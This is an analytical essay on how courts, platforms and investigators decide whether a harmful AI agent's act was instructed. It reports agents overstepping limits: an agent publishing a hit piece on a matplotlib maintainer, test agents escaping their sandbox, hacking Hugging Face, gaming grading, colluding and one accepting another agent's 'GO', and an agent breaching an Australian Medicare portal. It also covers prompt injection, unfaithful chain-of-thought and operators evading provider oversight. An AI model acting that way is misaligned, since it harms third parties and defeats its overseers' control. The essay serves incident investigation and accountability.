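The committee's own answer was proposed Rule 707. If a party offered AI output without an expert witness, and the same opinion from a person would count as expert testimony, the output would have to meet the reliability tests for experts. A log entry recording a payment isn't an opinion, so the rule shouldn't affect it. But if the caterer ran her log through an AI program and offered its conclusion that nobody had instructed the agent, the rule would probably apply.

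The first draft covered "machine-generated" evidence. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, objected that this would literally include a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, worried about location data and surveillance footage, according to the law firm Proskauer. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the wording to artificial intelligence and added that the party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert after all. Under the draft's explanatory note, courts would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

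Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May not to seek comment on the revised draft, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, describes a symposium planned for October on whether the rule was needed. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project.

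The committee has also drafted a rule on fabricated evidence, Rule 901(c), and is holding it in reserve. A party who claimed that generative AI had forged a log would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was forged. The party offering the log would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. This seems a fair way to treat an operator's screenshots. The baker couldn't force an inquiry just by saying that anyone can fake a transcript, but he could if the model provider's copy differed from the screenshots.

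### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

England's experience shows what can happen when courts trust computers too readily. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it was hard to meet and served little purpose. Courts then went back to presuming, under the common law, that machines work properly.

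That presumption helped the Post Office in the Horizon prosecutions. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that she hadn't received the data she needed to test Horizon. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

In 2019, in a civil case brought by more than 500 branch managers, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that staff at Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts without the manager knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the defendants to show otherwise. In many of the cases, the Post Office hadn't obtained Fujitsu's detailed audit data.

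Misra needed the system's fault reports and a record of who could alter her accounts. A hash chain alone wouldn't have saved her, because if a bug writes a false figure, the chain will correctly show that nobody has changed it since.

Reform of the evidence rule has been slow. In 2021, Paul Marshall, a barrister who had acted for some of the defendants, and several colleagues proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults and explain how they managed them. In January 2025, the presumption was still in force, and the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it in criminal cases.

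In cases involving agents, courts should distinguish the software that keeps the log from the model that chooses the actions. They can reasonably presume that ordinary logging software recorded a prompt correctly, provided the party relying on the log discloses any known faults and says who could edit it. They should not presume that the agent itself worked properly when the dispute is about whether it did. The caterer could easily meet the disclosure requirement if she used OpenClaw, because its developers discuss its faults in public. If she used a commercial service, only the developer might know of any faults, and the court would have to order the developer to disclose them.

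## Read the records: was the agent instructed?

The quickest way to read an agent's log is backwards, from the harmful act to the first place where its content appears. In the caterer's case, the baker's expert would search every prompt, configuration file, scheduled job and memory note for the baker's name. If the name first appears in a message the caterer typed two minutes before the emails went out, that nearly settles whether she instructed the agent. If it first appears on a web page the agent opened, or in the agent's own reasoning text, the caterer's story has strong support.

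Reading the records works only when they are complete, and often they aren't. The investigator then has to rely on indirect tests, most of which are better at showing whether software or a person wrote the words than whether a person asked for them.

### Timing

Moltbook is a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents, mostly ones running OpenClaw. People could also post through an agent's account, so when agents there seemed to found a religion and publish manifestos against humanity, nobody knew whether agents or people were responsible. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to find out from the timing of the posts. Moltbook's instructions had agents check the site at intervals of four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and a person prompting it at odd times should make them less even.

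Li measured how evenly an agent's posts were spaced using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts (roughly, how far a typical gap is from the average) divided by the average gap. Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 hours. The average is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.06, so the coefficient is about 0.02. Another agent leaves gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.3 and 7.4 hours. The average is again 4.0 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.9, so the coefficient is about 1.2. Li counted a coefficient below 0.5 as leaning towards autonomy and one above 1.0 as leaning towards human influence.

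The data covered two weeks and nearly 56,000 accounts, but only 9,838 had posted the five times Li required. Of these, 15.3 per cent leaned autonomous, 54.8 per cent leaned human and 29.9 per cent were unclear. Li had no posts known to be prompted or unprompted, so couldn't measure how often the method was right.

The main check used an outage at the start of February, when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach and reset every agent's login token. Operators then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were steering the irregular accounts.

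The check is weaker than it looks, because an operator who was watching closely would reconnect quickly even if the agent wrote all its own posts. Li also found that regular posters made up 47.9 per cent of active accounts in the first few days after the restart, a far larger share than before. Li's explanation is that they needed no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the description of the token reset.

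A bigger problem is that an agent can post irregularly without any human help, because it doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If it wakes exactly every four hours and posts a random half of the time, its coefficient will be about 0.7. If it posts one time in ten, the coefficient will be about 0.95. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to bring the coefficient below Li's threshold of 0.5.

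*Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active long-running Moltbook agents were irregular in their timing, though they were plainly automated. The busiest produced 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. That count includes comments, which Li left out because agents often write them in response to other people's posts, so the result isn't strictly comparable with Li's. Timing also differs between agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six web agents and found that Claude sent requests at a steady pace, while ChatGPT's intervals varied the most.

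Very regular or inhumanly fast timing is still good evidence that software did the posting. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) relies on such signs of automation to rule out human puppeteers for three Moltbook agents. But a person can control automated software. Li found four accounts that produced about a third of the collected comments, and when they commented on the same post, their comments were typically seconds apart. Li concluded that one person was running them with a script. The caterer could similarly schedule a job that attacks the baker every four hours, and its timing would look autonomous.

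### Writing style

Style can help show who typed a text, because models have recognisable habits and people make characteristic mistakes. But a model's prose looks much the same whether the operator asked for an attack or left the agent alone, so style can't show who wanted the text. An operator can also tell a model to make spelling mistakes, or have it polish something they wrote. Style is probably most useful in configuration files, where it may suggest that a person typed a sentence the operator attributes to the agent.

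### The chain from the goal to the act

Yao's questions about the chain between a human goal and a harmful step help classify a case, but an investigator first has to establish the facts by checking what the agent had read just before each step. The caterer's agent might have started from the scheduled prompt "find new customers", searched for local competitors, opened a page of hygiene inspections, confused two bakeries and drafted the email. If each step follows from the one before and no new message arrives in between, the caterer probably didn't ask for the lie. If the agent goes straight from a list of office addresses to an accusation against one baker, a prompt may be missing from the records, or the model may have invented the claim.

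A plausible chain from the goal to the emails doesn't rule out an instruction. Discrediting a competitor is one way to find customers, so the emails would fit that goal whether the model or the caterer thought of them. A short message such as "Yes, do that" is an instruction if the agent has just proposed the attack, so the investigator has to read it together with whatever was on the operator's screen.

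### Who wrote the configuration

A line such as "never lose a customer to a rival" might explain the emails, and it matters whether the caterer wrote it, it came with the software, or the agent added it. Comparing the file with the supplier's default version shows what was added. A version history shows when each addition was made, and if the agent made it, the log should contain a matching tool call.

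Agents do edit their own personality files. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes an OpenClaw agent whose personality file was mostly stock text, plus a short section on what the agent had learned. Lewis notes that a prompt injection can steer an agent into editing this file, so even with proof that the agent wrote a line, an investigator still needs to know what it had been reading at the time. The line may also have had no effect on the harmful act, whoever wrote it.

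### Running the agent again

To find out whether a line or a message affected what the agent did, investigators can restore the agent to its state just before the act and run it many times with the text and many times without it. They need repeated runs because the same input can lead to different outputs. They also need the same model version, settings, files, notes and web pages, in a closed environment where any emails the agent sends reach nobody.

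Suppose the caterer's agent accuses the baker in 2 of 100 runs with its ordinary configuration, and in 60 of 100 when the investigator adds the message "make the baker look bad". The message makes the accusation 30 times as likely. But the chance that the caterer sent such a message also depends on how likely she was to send one in the first place, so the accusation doesn't make it 30 times as likely that she did. The investigator is also only guessing at what she might have typed.

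After a result of 0 in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If thousands of businesses run similar agents every day, something that happens in 1 per cent of runs will regularly happen to some of them, and investigators only hear about the agents that did harm.

Asking the model what it would have done is a poor substitute for reading the records. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances. Its solution is to run the model again under those circumstances and look at the answer.

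### What the agent's own explanation is worth

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. To test how well this text reflects what drove an answer, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

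In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An investigator who has only an agent's messages to its operator is therefore missing the better evidence, which is the reasoning text.

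Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested models in a setup closer to the way agents work. They gave 15 models questions along with signs of the user's opinions, such as a profile or a set of emails, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among answers that followed the user's opinion, they counted how often the reasoning text recorded a decision to do so. For every model, the text recorded it more often when the opinion was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also recorded opinions stated outright more often than ones the model had to infer. Telling the models to attribute information to its source didn't reliably close the gap.

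Reasoning text thus seems to record typed orders better than other influences. It is more likely to omit the influence of an email or a web page, so it is a poor way to rule out prompt injection. These experiments used opinions and exam hints, though, and the results may differ for an order to attack someone.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied clues that a model could use only by working through them in writing. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), the reasoning text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using the clue. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, also from METR, suggests treating the text as a scratchpad rather than a narrative of the model's reasoning. An agent that researches a stranger, writes a long attack and publishes it has to plan several steps, so the text will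 probably contain traces of the plan even if it doesn't reveal the motive.

If the reasoning text doesn't mention an instruction, how strongly that suggests there was none depends on the model. Suppose the text would mention an instruction 90 per cent of the time, roughly the best rate Young found. Finding no mention is then ten times as likely if there was no instruction as if there was one. At the worst rate, about 40 per cent, it is only 1.7 times as likely. The rate for a current commercial model is uncertain, partly because the test is dated. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's warning that the results were less informative for Claude Opus 4 because it used planted clues much less often than earlier models did.

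An agent's later explanations deserve less weight. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which changes to a text would have changed their decision. Larger models did better, but one way of prompting them produced explanations that looked more human and were less faithful. An operator who asks "why did you ignore my rule?" has already told the agent part of the answer, that it ignored a rule.

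### The attack on matplotlib's maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked, had no log to read, so he has tried to reconstruct what happened from public traces and, later, a statement by the agent's anonymous operator.

The agent, an OpenClaw instance, used the name MJ Rathbun. It offered matplotlib a code change that cut the time for one operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new code, and because he had written up the task to give beginners practice. The maintainers later decided the gain was too fragile to be worth having. The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work, published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and insecurity, and linked to it under the rejected code. Willison (2026), a programmer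 who wrote about the incident the next day, also describes the agent answering the rejection with a link to its post.

The operator came forward about six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, they call the project a social experiment and say they told the agent to create its own scheduled jobs. They deny ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and say their messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". Among these denials, they also write "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". They probably left out a "not", but a lawyer would question them about the sentence.

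The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent did. As a result, no provider has a complete record, and anyone re-running the agent would first have to find out which model it was using that night.

The timing shows that software was doing the work, but not whether the operator instructed it. Shambaugh used public GitHub data to establish that the agent was active at regular intervals for 59 hours without a break, longer than a person would stay at a keyboard, and that it published the attack 8 hours in. The operator could have typed "hit back at him" in the seventh hour without changing that pattern, because a message takes seconds to send. A plot of activity by time of day didn't help either, because the agent was often replying to other people and so probably followed their hours.

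The style and speed of the writing also make it unlikely that the operator wrote the attack by hand, but they don't show whether the operator asked for it. The agent's posts are full of dashes, bold text and headings, and their apostrophes are straight. Shambaugh thinks the agent researched and wrote them faster than a human could. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes, and someone probably wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in, because its apostrophes are curly.

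*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own account of the day, describes how the agent researched Shambaugh's record after the request was closed, then wrote the post, published it and added the link. It mentions no instruction, but it is only text that a model produced afterwards. In a later comment, the agent wrote that its operator's guidance to stop arguing with maintainers came after the incident. That would help the operator, but the agent also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh rightly puts little weight on the comment.

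The configuration file is the most revealing evidence, if it is genuine. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down". Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, with everything else "fair game". Shambaugh compared the file with OpenClaw's default and found that some lines looked like model prose, while others sounded distinctly human. The operator says they don't know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared or changed. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment", so a person probably typed at least that one. The agent also posted a copy, which matches except that it lacks the last few lines. The operator could publish on the agent's blog too, so the two copies aren't independent.

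Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an agent. In the first scenario, he thinks the operator probably wrote some of the combative lines and the agent added others. For the third, he cites an estimate that 54 per cent of Moltbook activity came from people masquerading as bots. That appears to be Li's figure, but Li's figure is the share of classifiable accounts with irregular timing.

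These odds are the target's own judgement, and it is hard to say which way that would bias him. A human culprit would give him someone to hold responsible, while an autonomous attack fits the warnings about agents that he has published since. His estimate seems reasonable, but most of the physical evidence counts only against the human impostor. To decide whether the agent acted alone or followed a short order, he has little more than the operator's word, a configuration file the operator supplied and some weak clues about motive. *No One to Blame* (2026) concludes that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack. A court could leave that question open, since it would only have to decide whether somebody had asked for the attack.

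### How much evidence 75 per cent requires

Bayes' rule gives a way to check such an estimate. It starts with the odds before anyone looks at the evidence and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose a judge takes the starting odds from Moltbook, counting Li's regular accounts as autonomous and the irregular ones as human-directed, and leaving out the unclear ones. The odds of autonomy are then 15.3 to 54.8, or about 0.28 to 1, a probability of 22 per cent. To reach 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1, the judge needs evidence that is about 11 times (3 ÷ 0.28) more likely if the agent acted alone than if a human directed it.

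The matplotlib evidence may not be that strong. The 59 hours of activity and the machine-written prose are about as likely with a one-line order as without one, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. An operator who had ordered the attack might also deny it. The agent published an apology and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling, and nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral. If each of these three clues were twice as likely under autonomy and they were independent, the combined ratio would be 8 and the probability of autonomy about 69 per cent.

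The starting odds drawn from Moltbook are doubtful, however. Li's labels are unverified, and autonomous agents that post irregularly are counted as human. The ratio also counts accounts rather than individual posts, and an operator who often prompts an agent may not have ordered a particular post. Moltbook attracted people who wanted attention or had cryptocurrency to promote, so the ratio may not apply to a coding agent on GitHub. Because the labels rely on timing, a judge who uses them to set the starting odds can't then count the agent's steady timing as further evidence of autonomy.

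A better starting point would be the share of agents' abusive posts that turned out to have been ordered, but no one seems to have that figure. With even starting odds, a ratio of 3 is enough to reach 75 per cent, and a ratio of 11 gives 92 per cent. The calculation is therefore most useful for showing how much a conclusion depends on the starting assumption. It shouldn't replace a judge's or jury's assessment, and in *R v Adams* (1996) the English Court of Appeal disapproved of asking jurors to use Bayes' theorem.

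### What 75 per cent would decide

A court that agreed with Shambaugh's odds would see a 75 per cent chance that nobody ordered or approved the attack and a 25 per cent chance that the operator ordered, approved or wrote it. The table applies these odds to the possible rules, assuming the only question is whether the operator was behind the post.

| Who has to prove what | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
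| Shambaugh must prove the operator was behind it | Balance of probabilities | Operator wins |
| Shambaugh must prove the same, for example to get punitive damages | Clear and convincing evidence | Operator wins easily |
| The operator must produce some evidence of autonomy, then Shambaugh must disprove it | Balance of probabilities | Operator wins, if the court accepts the evidence produced |
| The operator must prove that nobody ordered or approved it | Balance of probabilities | Operator wins |
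| The operator must prove the same | Clear and convincing evidence | Operator probably loses |
| A prosecutor must prove the operator ordered it | Beyond reasonable doubt | Acquittal |
| The post counts as the operator's either way | None | Operator is responsible |

At a probability of 75 per cent, shifting the burden of persuasion makes no difference unless the standard of proof is also higher than usual. But a court might well trust the operator less than Shambaugh does. It might give no weight to an unsworn statement from an anonymous person whom nobody can question, or hold it against the operator if they had deleted the session transcripts. If either reduced the probability to 50 per cent, the burden would decide the case.

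### Careless configuration

An operator who proves that the agent acted alone may still be liable for how they set it up. In an American defamation claim by a private person, negligence is normally enough. The matplotlib operator had told the agent to push back and not to ask before replying, and had let it publish without review. That makes a fairly strong case for carelessness, regardless of who thought of the attack.

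Shambaugh would still have to identify a false statement of fact, and calling someone insecure is probably only an opinion. He says the agent's posts contained obvious factual errors, so there may be one. He would also have to prove that the operator was careless, as *Walters v OpenAI* shows. ChatGPT had given a journalist a fabricated allegation about the radio host Mark Walters, who sued in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that the court gave several independent reasons, including that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact and that Walters had failed to show negligence. Shambaugh's position is better on both points. The agent posted its attack publicly, and about a quarter of the comments he saw took its side. He can also point to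 particular choices the operator made.

Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself* suggests that Canadian courts may hold someone liable for defamation by an AI tool because of the roles and objectives they gave it, or because they failed to add safeguards. The configuration file would be central evidence in such a case too.

The operator might reply that the agent wrote the combative lines itself. The operator would still have been careless, but in a different way. The file included an instruction to tell the user about any change. Either the agent did so and the operator took no notice, or it didn't and the operator never checked a file they had left open to editing. Either way, the operator was running an agent with a public blog without knowing what its standing instructions were.

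A better defence is that nobody could have expected this result. Shambaugh himself finds the file remarkably ordinary, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, and he considers the attack the first of its kind. OpenClaw had also been popular for only a few weeks. But a rude and unfair post is hardly surprising when an agent is told to swear, call things out and never stand down, and can publish whatever it writes. An operator who used the same file today would find the argument much harder to make, because the incident is now well known.

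The operator's conduct after the attack is easier to judge. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why. The operator knew about the complaints because the agent had passed them on, but responded only by telling it to be more professional. Leaving the post up could also amount to ratifying it. A claim based on those six days wouldn't require anyone to have foreseen the attack, though Shambaugh could recover only for the harm that removing the post quickly would have prevented.

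Re-running the agent could also help Shambaugh prove negligence. If the agent attacked a maintainer in a substantial share of runs with the line about not standing down, and almost never without it, he could show that the line contributed to the harm and that the operator would have seen the risk in a few test runs beforehand.

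## How platforms and incident investigators decide

GitHub could have suspended the account that attacked Shambaugh without finding out whose idea the attack was. Under its terms, account owners are responsible for what their accounts do, so claiming that the agent acted alone can at most reduce an operator's penalty. Incident investigators do need to know where the idea came from, because rewording an instruction won't prevent the next attack if the instruction wasn't the cause. They use the answer to prevent harm and leave decisions about liability to others.

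### Rules for automated accounts

Under the terms GitHub introduced on 27 April 2026, software can't open an account. A person may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks, but must accept the terms on its behalf and provide a valid email address. Several people may direct the machine, but the owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Under these terms, the owner is responsible for an insult the agent posts, even if nobody told the agent to post it. But most free accounts don't require a real name, so GitHub may not know who the owner is.

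Wikipedia requires more in advance. The May 2024 version of its bot policy defines bots as programs that, once launched, can be assumed to need no further human decisions. Before starting, the operator must have a group of experienced volunteers approve each task and must identify their own account on the bot's page. The operator must also repair any damage the bot causes. If other editors can direct the bot, it has to verify who they are and disclose who asked for each edit. Anyone can then look up who operates the bot, which was hard to establish for the matplotlib attack.

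On some sites, users who blame an agent are in effect admitting that they broke the rules. Any Wikipedia administrator may block an automated account that lacks approval. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that editors also banned AI-generated text from articles in March, although people may still use AI to suggest edits to their own writing. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned AI agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission, so a buyer who tries to escape a purchase by saying that an agent made it alone has admitted breaking that rule. The social network X has no such general ban, but its automation rules hold account owners responsible for what applications do with their accounts.

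The claim can still affect the penalty. A moderator might reasonably warn an operator whose agent misread a request, but ban an operator who ordered an attack or ignored complaints about it.

### Suspending an account on weak evidence

In March 2026, volunteers on Wikipedia noticed that an account called TomWikiAssist was creating articles that read like AI output. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the account told them it was an OpenClaw agent running on Claude, and that an editor blocked it. Gizmodo reported the agent's claim, made on its blog, that its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia but that it had chosen the articles and made changes without human approval. The editors didn't have to establish whether this was true. One of them pointed out that they would treat a real agent and a person pretending to be one the same way.

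The agent also named a person as its operator. It could have got the name wrong or made it up, so the editors had good grounds to block the account but not to accuse that person. An editor had also used a piece of text meant to stop agents based on Claude, which worked the first time but failed a few days later. In public code records, the editors found signs that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. This suggests that the operator kept the agent going after the block, which would justify a harsher penalty, but it doesn't show that they ordered any of the edits.

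A platform can act on weaker evidence than a court because it decides only whether someone may use its service, under rules they accepted when they joined. It can also reverse a mistaken suspension, and an agent left running may post again within minutes. If a moderator thinks an account is 40 per cent likely to attack someone else tonight, suspending it for a day is easy to justify, although a court would not normally award damages on those odds. GitHub's terms go further and let it suspend anyone immediately, "with or without cause, with or without notice".

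A permanent ban needs better evidence because a mistake can do serious harm. A programmer who loses a GitHub account may lose years of work and access to an employer's code, and GitHub's terms exclude liability for losses from a suspension. Moderators who judge by writing style are especially likely to err. According to techyes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban*, Wikipedia's new rule states that some people write like AI models and requires more than stylistic signs before editors restrict anyone.

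Closing an account can also destroy evidence. GitHub normally deletes the contents of an account's repositories (the folders that hold its code and other files) within 90 days of termination, but keeps what the account contributed to other people's repositories. If GitHub had closed the matplotlib agent's account, the agent's comments under the rejected code would have survived, but its blog and the copy of its configuration file might not have. A platform should suspend the account and preserve its contents until any dispute is over.

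In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for a suspension. All but small companies must also accept free appeals for at least six months, and they can't let software alone decide them. A useful appeal would let the operator submit the log and show what they have changed. The table lists suggested responses for platforms.

| What the operator shows | Reasonable response |
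|---|---|
| A stranger had taken over the account | Restore it once the operator has secured it |
| The agent followed planted text | Restore it if the agent can no longer post after reading untrusted material |
| A complete log contains no instruction, and the operator stopped the agent promptly | Shorten the suspension and require a person to approve posts |
| A complete log contains no instruction, but the operator ignored complaints | Keep the suspension |
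| The operator offers only a statement that the agent acted alone | Keep the suspension and ask for the log |

### What caused the Hugging Face intrusion

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, including its standing instructions and the scaffolding around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access or a web page containing planted text. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a mind. A cognitive error is usually the last step before the harm, and system and contextual factors help explain why the agent made it.

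The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a good case to try this on because OpenAI later published a detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI says it was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some agents escaped their isolated environment, looked for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI counts this among "dangerous actions that no human directed".

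That claim covers only how the agents pursued an approved goal. OpenAI had told them to break into software, but not into Hugging Face's. One agent wrote in its reasoning text that the request covered the test target and no outside company, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. An investigator who searched the log only for messages from people would miss that instruction.

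Other agents dropped their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the whole group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task. Yao would probably classify some of this as drift.

The table sorts OpenAI's main findings into the three groups.

| Group | What OpenAI found | What could prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training had reinforced elaborate cheating, and the test lacked protections that OpenAI gives its customers | Reward agents for stopping safely, and use the same protections in tests |
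| Context | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents had found a way to exchange messages | Let agents report that a task is impossible, and isolate them better |
| Cognitive error | Agents misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them, and at least one accepted another agent's permission | Train agents to ask for clarification and distrust unauthorised instructions |

The misunderstanding about grading prolonged the intrusion. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating. But they had read online that the test would also check whether they had found it in the intended way, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The unsolved tasks mattered too, since 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

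OpenAI also reran the test after the incident. When the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions, their tendency to break into off-limits computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The agents may have chosen Hugging Face without being told to, but OpenAI's choice of setup made an intrusion much more likely.

Mistakes by managers have no obvious place in Ezell and colleagues' groups. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the unauthorised message system and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. They had the affected system repaired and testing resumed, and within a week agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI was also not running its monitoring software on these tests. It thinks the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the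 break-in.

The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has separate levels for supervision and the organisation. Investigators of agent incidents should add both levels. Otherwise they may explain in detail why an AI model made a bad decision but overlook the people who could have stopped the test in May.

### Who checked OpenAI's account

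Hugging Face could check only part of what happened from its own records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its model on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. Hugging Face's records could show only what the agents had done on its servers, while the evidence that nobody had directed them there was in OpenAI's prompts and reasoning texts.

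OpenAI was slower to publish. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared the victim's 23-page report in late July with the seven bullet points available from OpenAI. OpenAI's full technical report followed on 26 August. In July OpenAI had called the main model a "pre-release model", but in August it described a research model that it had never intended to release. An investigator should treat a company's first statement as provisional, even when there is no sign of bad faith.

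Several outsiders looked at OpenAI's evidence. Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that external advisers were helping with the review and that the company's own Safety and Security Committee was overseeing it. One adviser, the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate the findings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Their work makes the claim more credible than OpenAI's word alone would, but they needed records that OpenAI held.

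The value of such a check depends on how much access the outsiders have. Someone who reads 300 transcripts out of 100,000 can estimate how often agents cheat, but could easily miss the one in which an employee suggested a target. To test a claim that nobody gave an instruction, outsiders need to choose which records they see, read staff messages as well as the agents' transcripts, and question the people who ran the test. They should also report a precise result that someone else can check, such as "We found no human instruction in the complete records for these dates," rather than "the agent acted autonomously," which leaves out how thoroughly they looked.

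AI companies have begun to give outsiders access before anything goes wrong. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports.

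Anthropic compares these assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because bank examiners get their powers from the law and a bank can't negotiate the scope of their work. Embedded assessors could still be very useful after an incident, because they already know the systems and could ask for records on the first day, before the company has settled on an explanation. An agreement limited to testing new models wouldn't let them do this, so companies should include incident investigations in the agreement.

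### The Medicare portal and the late email

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first failed to obtain non-public data from one government body, then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. This case also fits the description of an unapproved means to an approved end, since the agent was looking for the kind of information it had been told to find.

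OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past runs. It could find the June break-in only because it still had the records. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its public inbox for reporting security problems. Staff read the message the next day and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

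On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and said the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). He was making an autonomy claim, but he did not use it to deny responsibility. A week earlier, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) had instead used the phrase "not authorised to", which could mean that OpenAI hadn't approved the access or that Australia hadn't. An investigator would want to know whether OpenAI directed the access, which concerns the company's conduct, and whether Australia permitted it, which concerns Australia's rights.

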